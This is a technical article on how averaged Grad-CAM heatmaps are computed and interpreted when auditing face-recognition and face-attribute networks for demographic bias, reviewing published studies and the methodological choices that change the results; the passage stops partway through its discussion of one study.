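# Averaged Grad-CAM heatmaps as evidence of what a face model relies on

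## What is inferred when the heatmaps of a group of faces are averaged?

Grad-CAM, short for Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, draws a heatmap over an image to mark the places that, by the method's own calculation, counted in favour of a neural network's output. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for networks that classify images, caption them or answer questions about them. Researchers who audit face analysis software have since used it to compare groups of people. They compute a heatmap for each photograph, average the heatmaps within groups such as women and men, and compare the averages. If the average for women is bright around the mouth and the average for men is bright around the forehead, they often conclude that the network uses different features for women and men. That conclusion combines several claims, and the heatmaps support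 some of them much better than others.

### What a network does with a face

A face model is a neural network that takes a face image and outputs either a score for some attribute or a code for recognising the person. Most models in this literature are convolutional networks, which take the image as a grid of pixel values and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer has many filters, which are small sets of weights that slide across the grid. At each position, a filter produces one number, which is high where the local patch matches the filter's pattern. Each filter's grid of numbers is called a feature map, or channel. Pooling steps between groups of layers merge neighbouring values, so the grids are smaller in later layers.

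VGG-Face, a face recognition network that many studies use, takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through five blocks of convolutional layers, then three further layers that mix information from the whole image. It outputs 2,622 numbers, one for each person in its training set (Tian, Xie and colleagues, 2021, *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*). Layers near the input respond to edges, textures and local detail, while later layers carry information about gender, age and identity, according to *Prediction error processing and sharpening of expected information across the face-processing hierarchy*. In the last convolutional layer of networks of this family, a feature map has only 14 by 14 cells, and a mouth on a tightly cropped face covers a handful of them.

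Face models differ in their outputs. An attribute classifier gives each label a raw score, called a logit, which a final step turns into a probability. For example, in *Beyond Performance Disparities*, Park and He (2026) trained a classifier to predict the label "attractive" in CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each.

A face recognition network instead outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. In the classic version, *FaceNet* (Schroff, 2015), the network learns to produce embeddings so that the distance between two of them measures how similar the faces are. The networks tested in *DenseFace* (Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues, 2026) produce 512 numbers per face. Systems usually compare two embeddings by the angle between them and declare a match when the similarity passes a threshold. A system's false match rate is the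 share of pairs of different people that it wrongly accepts as the same person.

This difference matters because Grad-CAM explains one chosen number. A classifier already outputs class scores, any of which can be that number. With an embedding, the analyst has to define one, such as the similarity between two photographs, and a different choice can give a different heatmap.

The groups being compared, called subgroups, are sets of images that share one or more labels, such as "young" and "female". Annotators usually assigned those labels by eye. Park and He point out that no information exists about who labelled the faces in CelebA as male or not male, or how consistently they did it. Comparing "women" with "men" in such data therefore means comparing faces that unknown annotators perceived as women with faces they perceived as men.

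### From one heatmap to an average

To make a Grad-CAM map, the analyst picks an output score and a late convolutional layer. For each feature map in that layer, the method estimates how much the score would rise if the feature map's values rose slightly, and uses that estimate as its weight. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and keeps only the positive values. This gives one number for each cell of the layer's grid, which software enlarges to the size of the photograph and overlays in colour.

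A single Grad-CAM heatmap is a poor basis for a claim about a model. In *FaceX*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) deliberately biased a gender classifier by training it on photographs in which 99% of the women wore lipstick and 99% of the men did not, so lipstick was an easy shortcut to the right answer. Yet the Grad-CAM maps for six random faces marked the mouth inconsistently, and someone who saw only a few of them could have missed the shortcut. Reviewing hundreds of maps by hand is slow, and two people may interpret them differently.

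In *Towards Explaining Demographic Bias through the Eyes of Face Recognition Models*, Fu and Damer (2022) report the same difficulty in face recognition with Score-CAM, a related heatmap method. Because single maps varied so much with pose, expression and illumination, they considered it virtually pointless to draw general conclusions about demographic groups from them. Some studies still argue from selected examples. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) describes a gender difference in 12 representative maps and extends it to a whole dataset. Twelve faces alone are too few to support that generalisation. An average over the whole dataset would at least take every face into account.

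An averaged map is the cell-by-cell mean of the maps of all selected images in a subgroup. Averaging is meant to cancel out the peculiarities of individual photographs and keep the patterns that recur. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar, 2021) gives some support to this. John and colleagues made heatmaps by covering small patches of a face and recording how far the network's confidence fell, moved each heatmap onto a standard frontal face, and averaged them. The main pattern was visible after 100 random images, and the average hardly changed beyond 1,000. These figures do not apply directly to averaged Grad-CAM maps, because the heatmaps were made differently and the faces were aligned with unusual care. They do show that a face model can have a stable average map, which is useful to an auditor who wants to describe the model rather than one photograph.

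### Four claims in one pair of maps

Suppose a classifier scores faces for the label "young", and an auditor averages its Grad-CAM maps within each of two subgroups, A and B. On a scale from 0 to 1, group A's average is 0.7 at the mouth and 0.2 at the forehead, and group B's values are the reverse. The auditor might infer four claims from these averages, each stronger than the last.

1. **Brightness:** the average map is brighter at the mouth for group A than for group B, and brighter at the forehead for group B.
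2. **Sensitivity:** the network's output is more sensitive to the mouth in group A, and to the forehead in group B.
3. **Property:** the network uses something in particular in those places, such as lipstick in group A and the hairline in group B.
4. **Unequal encoding:** the network encodes the two groups unequally, and this causes it to make more errors on one of them.

The brightness claim is arithmetic, and anyone can check it for these images, this layer and this score by comparing the two averages. Whether the difference would hold in a new sample of faces is a statistical question, but the claim is not about how the network works.

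A sensitivity claim is about how the model's output would change if the faces were different, but Grad-CAM maps are made from unaltered faces. The auditor could test the claim directly by greying out the mouth in every photograph and recording the change in the logit for "young". If the logit moved by 1.2 on average in group A and by 0.4 in group B, that would support the claim independently of the heatmaps.

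Even that result would not show which property of the region the model relies on. A mouth region can contain lipstick, lip shape, teeth, a smile, a moustache and the lines around the lips, and a grey patch removes them all together. Sarridis and colleagues say their own regional summaries give the "where" but not the "what", and Park and He make the same point about spatial heatmaps in general. To single out lipstick, the auditor needs pairs of photographs that differ in lipstick and in as little else as possible.

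We can also use such pairs to define reliance. A model relies on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, changes the model's output. If f(x) is the output on face x, and x′ is the same face with the lipstick removed, then the effect of lipstick on the output for that face is f(x) − f(x′). The further this difference is from zero, the more the model relies on lipstick.

An embedding is a list of numbers rather than a single score, so the corresponding measure is how far the embedding moves when the face is changed. Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, measured this in two face recognition networks. They replaced the eyes or mouth of a face with those of another person, or changed the distance between the eyes or between the nose and the mouth, and compared the representations before and after.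 Both kinds of change affected the representations, but changes in spacing had the larger effect. This is evidence, obtained without a heatmap, that the networks rely on spacing as well as on the features themselves. Reliance on spacing would be hard to show in a heatmap, because the distance between two features is not located in any one cell.

Unequal encoding means that the same change in a facial feature moves the output by different amounts in different subgroups. If removing lipstick lowers the logit for "young" by 0.8 on average in group A and by 0.2 in group B, the network encodes lipstick unequally. If removing lipstick lowers the logit by 0.5 on average in both groups, the network relies on lipstick but encodes it equally.

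The fourth claim adds that the unequal effect of lipstick causes the unequal errors between groups. A gap of 0.6 in that effect may push many faces across the decision threshold or hardly any, depending on how close to the threshold they were. Errors can also be unequal for other reasons, such as one group's photographs being blurrier. Supporting this claim requires showing that the gap in errors shrinks when the gap in lipstick's effect does.

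Published studies draw conclusions of different strengths from averaged heatmaps. *Distill and De-bias* (2021) finds dissimilar average maps for men and women and says only that the difference might lead to gender bias. *SensitiveLoss* (2020) takes more even maps across ethnic groups as a sign of better representation. *Deep Learning for Face Recognition* (2019) goes furthest, concluding from differing mean maps that networks encode race-specific information and so acquire an own-race bias, meaning higher accuracy on the race they were trained on. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Attention Balance Network*, built a training method on the premise that networks respond to different facial regions for different races. However, Fu and Damer found almost identical group averages in two networks with clearly unequal error rates, so unequal errors do not guarantee a difference in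 heatmap brightness.

### Another sense of "unequal encoding"

Some face recognition research uses words like these differently, to mean that the network represents one group's faces less distinctly than another's. The first group's embeddings lie close together, which is more plainly called crowding, and the network has more trouble telling those people apart.

Tian and colleagues measured crowding in VGG-Face, a network for which about 87% of the people in the training set were white. They computed how similar the network's representation of each person was to those of others of the same race, and how far each face lay from the average of all faces. White faces were the most spread out. The network also identified faces more accurately the further they were from the average (correlation 0.58). When the researchers retrained the network on Asian faces only, the accuracy gap between white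 and Asian faces reversed, and when they used equal numbers of each, it disappeared.

Later work found similar patterns in other networks. *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) reports higher similarity among African faces than among Caucasian ones, and links it to the higher rate of false positives for African faces. Female faces were also more tightly packed than male ones. Bultygov and colleagues found that photographs of the same person were about equally close together whatever the person's race, but different people lay closer together in the non-Caucasian groups.

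Crowding is more directly connected to false matches than any heatmap is, because a system that accepts pairs above a similarity threshold will accept more pairs of different people when their embeddings are close together. But crowding concerns the distances between faces, not the effect of changing a feature within a face. A network could crowd one group's embeddings and still respond to a moved hairline in the same way in both groups. Evidence of crowding therefore doesn't confirm what an auditor infers from a pair of average heatmaps, even when both suggest that the same group is disadvantaged.

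### Why auditors use averaged maps anyway

There are good practical reasons to use averaged maps. A Grad-CAM map takes one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, with no retraining. Covering the face patch by patch takes a separate forward pass for every position of the patch, and Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM reduces the computation by an order of magnitude or more. The auditor can also reuse existing photographs and labels, whereas controlled pairs of faces have to be found or created, and it is difficult to edit lipstick without changing anything else.

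Heatmaps can also suggest new hypotheses. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It reached only 82% accuracy in testing. Individual Grad-CAM maps, not averaged ones, highlighted the face and hairstyle. The researchers then counted the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%. The count and the retraining are good evidence that the imbalance hurt the classifier. They don't show that it relied on hairstyle, since more balanced data would have made any other sign of gender less predictive too.

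John and colleagues computed a true average of their gender classifier's heatmaps. They expected it to be bright around the mouth, jaw and cheeks, where facial hair and bone structure differ between men and women, but it was brightest at the corners of the eyes. They guessed that the network, trained on photographs of celebrities, had learned to use eye make-up, and tested this on a few photographs of people with and without make-up. The network's confidence in "male" fell whenever a man wore make-up, sometimes enough to change its answer. Its confidence in "female" fell by less when a woman wore none. The test is weak because it used only a few pictures from the internet, and lighting and expression may have changed along with the make-up. It is still relevant to whether the network uses eye make-up, which the average map alone could not have settled.

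## How is an averaged Grad-CAM map computed?

An analyst who averages Grad-CAM maps has to choose a score, a layer, a way to scale each map, and a way to align the faces. Published studies differ at nearly every step. Some differences are cosmetic, but others can move the brightest part of the average from the forehead to the mouth, even with the same network and photographs.

### The score

The score can be any number that the network computes through differentiable steps, meaning steps for which one can calculate how a small change in the input changes the output. For an attribute classifier, Selvaraju and colleagues use the logit of the chosen class. Other analysts use the probability, which networks usually compute with the softmax function.

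Whether Grad-CAM is computed from the logit or the probability matters more for an average than for a single map. Suppose a classifier has one logit for "young" and converts it into a probability p. A small change in the logit changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much, so the probability map is the logit map multiplied by p(1 − p). The two maps therefore have the same pattern for any one face. But the factor is 0.25 for a face with p = 0.5 and about 0.01 for a face with p = 0.99, so the first face gets about 25 times the weight of the second in a raw average of probability maps.

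With several classes the pattern changes as well. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that, before negative values are dropped, the probability map for a class c is

E(c, probability) = p(c) × Σ p(k) × [E(c, logit) − E(k, logit)],

where the sum runs over all the other classes k. Regions that count equally for every class therefore cancel out. That is an argument for probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) also favours them in general, but suggests that Grad-CAM may do better with logits because it is prone to vanishing gradients. For an auditor who averages unscaled maps, the 25-fold difference in weight is a further reason to use the logit.

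The analyst must also decide whether to explain the same label for every face or whichever label the network predicts. If a classifier calls most of group A "young" and most of group B "not young", maps of the predicted label will mostly show evidence for "young" in group A and for "not young" in group B. In a network with a single logit, the analyst computes the map for "not young" by reversing the sign of every gradient, which Selvaraju and colleagues call a counterfactual explanation. A cell that is bright in one map is always dark in the other. An analyst who mixes the two kinds of map could therefore find a large difference between the groups that comes only from their different predictions.

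### A score for a stranger's face

A face recognition network has a logit for each person in its training set, but auditors usually test it on people outside that set, who have no logit. In *Algorithmic Discrimination*, Serna, Morales and colleagues (2019) describe the target of their Grad-CAM maps as "an individual identity". Their networks were trained on VGGFace2, but the maps show faces from DiveFace, so this description doesn't make clear which number they differentiated.

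A common solution is to bring in a second photograph and use the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, a and b, as the score:

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which depends only on the angle between them. *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (2023) sends gradients back from this number to find the parts of each photograph that contribute to a match or a non-match. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025) does the same with LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, for two photographs of one person.

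*FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026), a paper that proposes another heatmap method, reports that some researchers leave out the division and differentiate a · b alone. This choice can determine whether there is a map at all. If a photograph is compared with itself and the second copy is held fixed, the cosine similarity is at its maximum of 1, so every gradient is zero and the map is blank. The product a · b still grows if the first embedding gets longer, so it does produce a map. Pairs of very similar photographs come close to this extreme.

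Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Grad-CAM for Embedding Networks*, used three images instead of two: an anchor, an image of the same category and an image of a different category. Their score was the loss that such networks minimise in training,

loss = max(0, D(anchor, same) − D(anchor, different) + δ),

where D is the squared distance between two embeddings and δ is a margin. In exploratory tests this gave more accurate maps than the difference between the two distances, which in turn did better than a single distance. Chen and colleagues then measured how much of each map's brightness fell inside a box drawn around the object, using photographs of birds. A uniform map scored 0.543, Grad-CAM with one triplet 0.615, and Grad-CAM with weights averaged over 50 triplets 0.643. When they kept only the 50 channels with the highest weights, the score rose to 0.760. The network was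 the same throughout, so the choice of comparison images and channels alone changed the maps considerably.

Two methods avoid pairing each new image with another. Chen and colleagues store the channel weights of their training images and give each new image the weights of its nearest neighbour. *Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks* (Bachhawat, 2024) proposes a version that reduces to ordinary Grad-CAM when the network is a classifier.

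If an audit uses pairs of images, the averaged map depends on how the images are paired. Pairs showing the same person produce maps of what supports a correct match. To explain false matches, an auditor needs pairs showing different people and has to decide whether both people should come from the same subgroup.

### The layer and its grid

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend computing the map from the last convolutional layer, as a compromise between information about what is in the image and where it is. Later layers discard spatial information. In their tests on two networks, maps from progressively earlier layers located the object less and less well. In a 200-layer network, the maps changed little between most neighbouring layers but more where the output dimensions changed.

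Using a late layer gives the map a coarse grid. In many current networks the final grid is 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. With a 14 by 14 grid, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. An eyebrow on a tightly cropped face is thinner than a 32-pixel cell, and the upper lip can share a cell with the base of the nose. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps missed the thin frames of bicycles even at 14 by 14, and they suspected that the coarse grid was the reason.

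In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) increased the final grid of a network called GoogLeNet from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14 by removing its last convolutional layers, and then retrained it. The share of images on which the network failed to locate the object within five guesses fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, but it classified images slightly less accurately than the original.

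A cell's value can also depend on a much larger area of the image than the square beneath it. Zhang and Günther altered an image's pixels step by step to push one cell of a 7 by 7 grid towards zero, then recorded which pixels had changed. The changes stayed near the cell in a 34-layer face recognition network, but in networks of 50 and 101 layers, cells in the top row depended on the centre of the face. For such networks, a bright top row on the heatmap need not mean that the network used the forehead, and averaging thousands of maps would not correct the error.

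### From gradients to one heatmap

Write y for the score, Aₖ(i, j) for the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and Z for the number of cells in the grid, which is 49 for a 7 by 7 grid. A backward pass then gives the gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), the rate at which the score rises when that one value rises. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the grid to get one weight per channel:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).

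The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with zero in place of any negative total:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)).

Here is the calculation for a miniature layer with two feature maps and only three cells, with weights of 1 and −0.5.

| | Forehead | Nose | Mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Feature map 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | −2 | 0 | 5 |
| Grad-CAM map | 0 | 0 | 5 |

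The weights make the heatmap depend on an output. Without them, a picture of the same layer shows only where its filters responded. The "salient regions" in *Deep Learning for Face Recognition* are pictures of this kind, made by enlarging the responses of the final convolutional layer and laying them over the face. The class activation maps in the same paper are a separate analysis. They look similar but, unlike the salient regions, they depend on a score.

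Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because these probably belong to other objects in the image. When they kept the negative values, the error in locating the main object in labelled photographs from ImageNet rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This reasoning suits a photograph of a dog beside a cat, but a cropped face has no second object, so a negative cell is usually a part of the face that counts against the label, such as a lined forehead when the label is "young". An auditor may well want to know about such parts.

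Dropping negative values before averaging also changes the mean. If the forehead has the value −2 in one face and +2 in another, the mean is 0. If the analyst drops negatives first, the values become 0 and 2, and the mean is 1. Analysts usually use this order, so a region is bright whenever it counts in favour of the label in some faces, however strongly it counts against the label in others.

### When Grad-CAM equals the original CAM

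Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping or CAM, which Zhou and colleagues introduced for one type of network. In this type, the network averages each final feature map over the whole grid (global average pooling), and a single linear layer turns the averages into logits:

y = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j),

where wₖ is the learned weight that connects channel k to the class and b is a constant. CAM uses the learned weights directly, so its value in each cell is

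M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j).

Grad-CAM gets its channel weights by differentiating the logit y. If one value Aₖ(i, j) rises by a small amount, the channel's average rises by 1/Z of that amount, and the logit by wₖ/Z of it. The gradient is therefore wₖ/Z in every cell, and so is its average over the cells, αₖ. The Grad-CAM map before negative values are removed is then M(i, j)/Z. Selvaraju and colleagues give this proof and note that the constant 1/Z disappears when software rescales the map for display. The constant doesn't affect the pattern in an unscaled average either, because it is the same for every face.

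In these networks, adding up M(i, j)/Z over all cells gives y − b, so each cell's value is exactly its share of the logit. If the learned weights in the miniature example are 3 and −1.5 and b is 0, the logit is 3 × 2 − 1.5 × 2 = 3, because both feature maps have a mean of 2. The weighted sums −2, 0 and 5 also add up to 3. The final heatmap, with its negatives removed, adds up to 5 and no longer accounts for the logit.

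In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) used a network of this type, ResNet-18. They kept the filters it had learned from ImageNet and trained only the final linear layer to predict "attractive". If the score is the logit, the channel weights are the same for every face, so two faces can have different maps only because their feature maps differ.

As Zhang and Günther explain, face recognition networks usually flatten the final feature maps into one long list, so each cell of each channel has its own connection to the embedding. The gradients therefore vary across the grid, and averaging them loses information. Suppose a feature map has the value 2 everywhere, and its gradients are 3 at the forehead, 0 at the nose and −3 at the mouth. Their average is 0, so Grad-CAM ignores the channel, although a small increase in its value would raise the score at the forehead and lower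 it at the mouth. Element-wise variants of Grad-CAM multiply each value by its own gradient, which keeps both effects. An auditor of a recognition network should at least check whether the averaged heatmap looks the same with such a variant.

### Scaling each face

Software enlarges the small grid to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted mean of the nearest cells and so smooths the heatmap without adding detail. Analysts then often rescale the heatmap, either by dividing it by its largest value or by stretching it so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1. Rescaling is harmless for a single picture because it only sets the colours, but rescaling each heatmap before averaging changes how much each face contributes to the average.

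For example, two faces might have raw values for the forehead, nose and mouth of (10, 0, 2) and (0, 0.2, 1). Scaling each face's values to run from 0 to 1 gives (1, 0, 0.2) and (0, 0.2, 1).

| How the analyst treats each face | Mean at forehead | Mean at nose | Mean at mouth | Brightest region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps raw values | 5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | Forehead |
| Scales each face to 0–1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Mouth |
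| Makes each face's values add up to 1 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.5 | Mouth |

The raw average peaks at the forehead because face 1 has much larger values. Scaling gives both faces the same range, and the average then peaks at the mouth. Both averages are valid, but they measure different things. The raw average measures how large a region's values are across the group, so a few faces with strong maps can dominate it. The average of scaled maps measures how large a region's values tend to be relative to the rest of the same face, so faint maps have as much influence as strong ones. A third face with raw values of (0, 0.002, 0.01) would have the same scaled map as face 2, even though its values are a hundred times smaller. A map with no positive values cannot be scaled, so the analyst has to leave it out or count it as zeros.

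Scaling also limits what the overall brightness of an averaged map can mean. If each map is scaled to a maximum of 1 before averaging, a dimmer group average may mean only that the bright spots are smaller or more scattered. Serna and colleagues compare the mean brightness of maps between demographic groups, so the meaning of their comparison depends on whether the maps were scaled first.

### Aligning the faces

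Averaging cell by cell depends on each cell covering the same part of every face. Suppose the mouth is the only bright region, and it falls in row 5 of the grid for half the faces and row 6 for the rest. The average then has two rows at half brightness instead of one at full brightness. If pose varies more in one subgroup's photographs, that alone will make its average more blurred.

Most face recognition pipelines align photographs before the network processes them. Fu and Damer, for example, used a face detector to find each face, then shifted, rotated and resized it to fit a standard crop of 112 by 112 pixels. This kind of alignment corrects a tilted or off-centre face, but it cannot turn a face in profile to the front, and it does not bring every feature of a long face and a short face to the same place. Fu and Damer also included the map of each photograph's mirror image in the average,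 to make up for asymmetry.

Canonical Saliency Maps, a method by John and colleagues, moves the heatmap onto a standard face after the face model has processed the photograph. A separate network fits a three-dimensional face mesh to the photograph, and the same mesh is fitted to a neutral frontal face, so each mesh point, such as the tip of the nose, has a known position in both images. When the researchers cover a point in the photograph, they add the resulting drop in the model's confidence to the matching position on the standard face.

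The points are not evenly spread once the mesh is flattened into an image, so pixels where the points are denser accumulate more values. John and colleagues correct for this by dividing each pixel's total by the number of times they updated it. Without the correction, the nose did not stand out, because few points lie on it.

They also tested whether the extra alignment helped. Using Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs from the web, they built average maps with no alignment, with ordinary alignment by facial landmarks, and with the mesh. They then darkened the regions highlighted in each average map and measured the effect on the network's confidence. The mesh gave the best results on all three measures.

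An analyst could project Grad-CAM maps onto a standard face in the same way, because the mesh does not depend on how the heatmap was made. The projection would put a bright cell in the right place on the face, but it could not make the cell smaller. Hair and background lie outside the mesh, so the projection would hide a difference between groups that came from hairstyle.

### The mean and the picture

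For a subgroup of N faces with maps L₁ to L_N, the averaged map is

L̄(i, j) = (1/N) Σₙ Lₙ(i, j).

The formula does not specify which faces to include. Park and He selected the 64 images in each subgroup with the highest predicted probability of "attractive", so their averages may not represent typical members of the subgroup.

Each average heatmap was laid over the average face of its subgroup. This helps the viewer identify the facial features under the bright regions, but average faces are blurred, and the hairline or chin may sit at a different height in each. Colours can also mislead if software stretches each group's average to the full range from blue to red, because a peak of 0.3 in one group then looks as red as a peak of 0.9 in another. Groups need a shared colour scale or, better, a third picture showing one average minus the other.

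### Score-CAM: weights without gradients

In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) object to how Grad-CAM computes its weights. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and it can be close to zero even when a channel matters. In one example, they compared three feature maps by keeping only the part of the image each one highlighted. The map with the largest Grad-CAM weight (0.035, against 0.027 and 0.021) raised the class score least.

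Score-CAM measures this effect directly. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, scales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by it, so that only the regions where the channel responded remain visible. If X is the image, Hₖ the scaled feature map, X₀ a baseline image and f the score, the channel's contribution is

Cₖ = f(X × Hₖ) − f(X₀),

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The method turns these contributions into weights, and then adds up the feature maps and drops negatives as Grad-CAM does. In the published algorithm, the weights are exp(Cₖ) divided by the sum of exp(Cₖ) over all channels, which makes every weight positive. A channel that lowers the score therefore still adds some brightness to the map.

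Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM and Grad-CAM maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by hiding the half of each image that the map marked as less important. The class score fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM and 47.8% with Grad-CAM, so Score-CAM had kept more of what the network used. However, Score-CAM requires one pass through the network for every channel, or about two thousand passes per photograph for a 50-layer ResNet, which has 2,048 channels in its final layer.

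Score-CAM does not use gradients, but someone still has to choose a score and decide how to scale, align and average the coarse feature maps it combines.

### What a study has to report

Three published recipes show how much "averaged activation map" can cover.

| | Park and He | Fu and Damer | Serna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 classifier for "attractive" | Two recognition networks, with 50 and 100 layers | 50-layer recognition network |
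| Heatmap | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Layer | Final convolutional layer | Fourth block | "First filter of the third convolutional block" |
| Faces in each average | 64 highest-scoring | All images in the group | 20 chosen at random |

The layer in the last column is hard to interpret because Grad-CAM combines all the filters of a layer, and a single filter gives only one feature map. In their method sections, neither Park and He nor Fu and Damer state whether they rescaled each face's map before averaging. This choice moved the peak in the example above.

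To reproduce an averaged map, another researcher needs to know:

- the network, its training data, and the size and alignment of the input photographs;
- the score, including whether it is a logit or a probability, and whether the label is fixed or predicted;
- for a recognition network, the similarity formula and the rule for choosing partner photographs;
- the exact layer and the size of its grid;
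- the heatmap method, and whether negative values were dropped before or after averaging;
- the scaling of each face's map, and the treatment of blank maps;
- any alignment or mirroring of the maps themselves;
- the number of faces in each subgroup and the rule for selecting them;
- the colour scale and the face under the overlay.

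## Do face recognition networks show different average maps for different groups?

Between 2019 and 2022, four research teams averaged heatmaps from face recognition networks and compared the averages between groups of people. Three reported clear differences. The fourth found nearly identical averages, even though the networks it tested made several times as many false matches in some groups as in others. These studies describe the networks of that period, not current systems, and the reasons for their disagreement are still unsettled.

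### Networks trained on a single group

*Deep Learning for Face Recognition* compares two networks rather than one network's maps for two groups. The researchers trained one copy of LightCNN-9, a small network, on white faces and another on Black faces. They averaged the class activation maps separately for each person, so each published average describes one person, not a racial group. In the examples shown, maps from the network trained on white faces are brightest around the eyes, with some brightness along the edge of the face. Maps from the network trained on Black faces are brightest around the nose, lips and chin. The researchers judged this difference by eye.

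They also tested each network on both groups. The table gives the share of same-person pairs that each network accepted, with the threshold set to accept 1% of different-person pairs.

| | Tested on white faces | Tested on Black faces |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on white faces | 79.2% | 34.3% |
| Trained on Black faces | 28.9% | 84.3% |

Each network did far better on its own group, but the training collections differed in more than race. The white faces came from CMU Multi-PIE, a laboratory collection with about 44,000 photographs of 336 people under varied lighting. The Black faces came from MORPH, with about 52,000 photographs of 10,409 people. The researchers trained on 70% of the people in each collection, so the network for white faces learned to distinguish about 235 people, with some 130 photographs of each, while the network for Black faces learned to distinguish about 7,300 people,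 with five photographs of each. Any of these differences could have changed the maps.

The researchers tried to rule out the collections as the cause by testing both networks on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), a set of web photographs in four groups labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. On the Caucasian faces, the network trained on Black faces did about 22% worse than the other. Using RFW removes the advantage of a familiar test set, but the networks had still learned from different collections. The result would be the same if the MORPH-trained network were worse at web photographs of anyone. The figure for African faces would help settle this, but the paper reports only a "similar trend". The test also covered only accuracy, not the maps.

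The most useful part of the face can change with the photographs, even when the networks stay the same. In *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) trained separate networks on small patches of the face and tested the same networks on several collections of photographs. On most collections, patches from the lower half of the face gave better accuracy than patches from the upper half. The upper patches did better on Hadrian, a collection where beards and moustaches vary a lot between the paired photographs.

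A fairer comparison uses one network and one collection. In *Unravelling the Effect of Image Distortions for Biased Prediction* (2021), Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues used white and Black faces from MORPH alone. They covered one region in one photograph of each pair and measured how accurately four pre-trained networks matched the pairs. These are some of their results for ArcFace, a recognition network named after its training method.

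| Region covered | White | Black | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Eyes | 95.2% | 90.0% | 96.1% | 86.1% |
| Nose | 90.5% | 80.8% | 92.4% | 75.0% |
| Mouth | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| Forehead | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |

The eyes and nose mattered in every group, and the mouth and forehead hardly mattered in any. But covering the nose lowered accuracy by about twice as many percentage points for Black faces as for white faces. Three of the four networks did worse on Black faces when the nose was covered, and the fourth, a ResNet-50, did slightly better on them. These results don't look like those of a network that uses the eyes for white people and the nose for Black people.

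*Deep Learning for Face Recognition* also reports results for two larger networks that other teams had trained on millions of photographs. Pictures of where the final layer responded looked alike for both races and covered almost the whole face. Yet on RFW, one network scored 90.6% on Caucasian faces and 77.3% on African faces, and the other scored 90.4% and 76.4%. When the researchers trained the networks further on one race, the responses shifted to the eyes for white faces and to the nose and centre of the face for Black faces. The choice of training photographs can evidently move the bright regions, but a network can also produce similar pictures for two groups while recognising one of them much less accurately.

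### One network, several groups

Serna and colleagues compared six groups using a single ResNet-50. For each group, they averaged the Grad-CAM maps of 20 randomly chosen faces and reported the mean value of the averaged map. They also measured false match rates on a much larger sample, at the threshold where the network wrongly rejects 0.1% of same-person pairs.

| Ancestry and gender | Mean map value | False match rate |
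|---|---|---|
| European, men | 0.23 | 1.60% |
| European, women | 0.19 | 1.96% |
| Sub-Saharan African or South Asian, men | 0.21 | 2.15% |
| Sub-Saharan African or South Asian, women | 0.18 | 3.61% |
| East Asian, men | 0.12 | 3.25% |
| East Asian, women | 0.13 | 5.07% |

Groups with dimmer maps tended to have more false matches. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.77, but with only six groups, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 10% of the time. East Asian men had the dimmest map but fewer false matches than African and South Asian women, whose map was about 50% brighter. East Asian men and women had almost the same brightness, but the women's false match rate was more than 50% higher.

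Even a perfect correlation would be hard to interpret, because a map's mean value describes how bright it is, not where it is bright. Serna and colleagues also found that scores for photo pairs of the same person were distributed similarly in the best and worst groups, while scores for pairs of different people were not. The network had trouble telling East Asian women apart, which suggests that their embeddings are crowded together, and a heatmap does not measure that crowding.

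*Distill and De-bias* selected its photographs more carefully, using only faces from the IJB-C benchmark that were turned no more than five degrees to either side. The researchers ran Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer of a 50-layer ArcFace network and averaged the maps by gender and by skin tone. They then computed the cosine similarity of the averages, treating each map as a long list of numbers. For maps without negative values, a cosine similarity of 1 means the patterns are identical, and 0 means the bright areas do not overlap.

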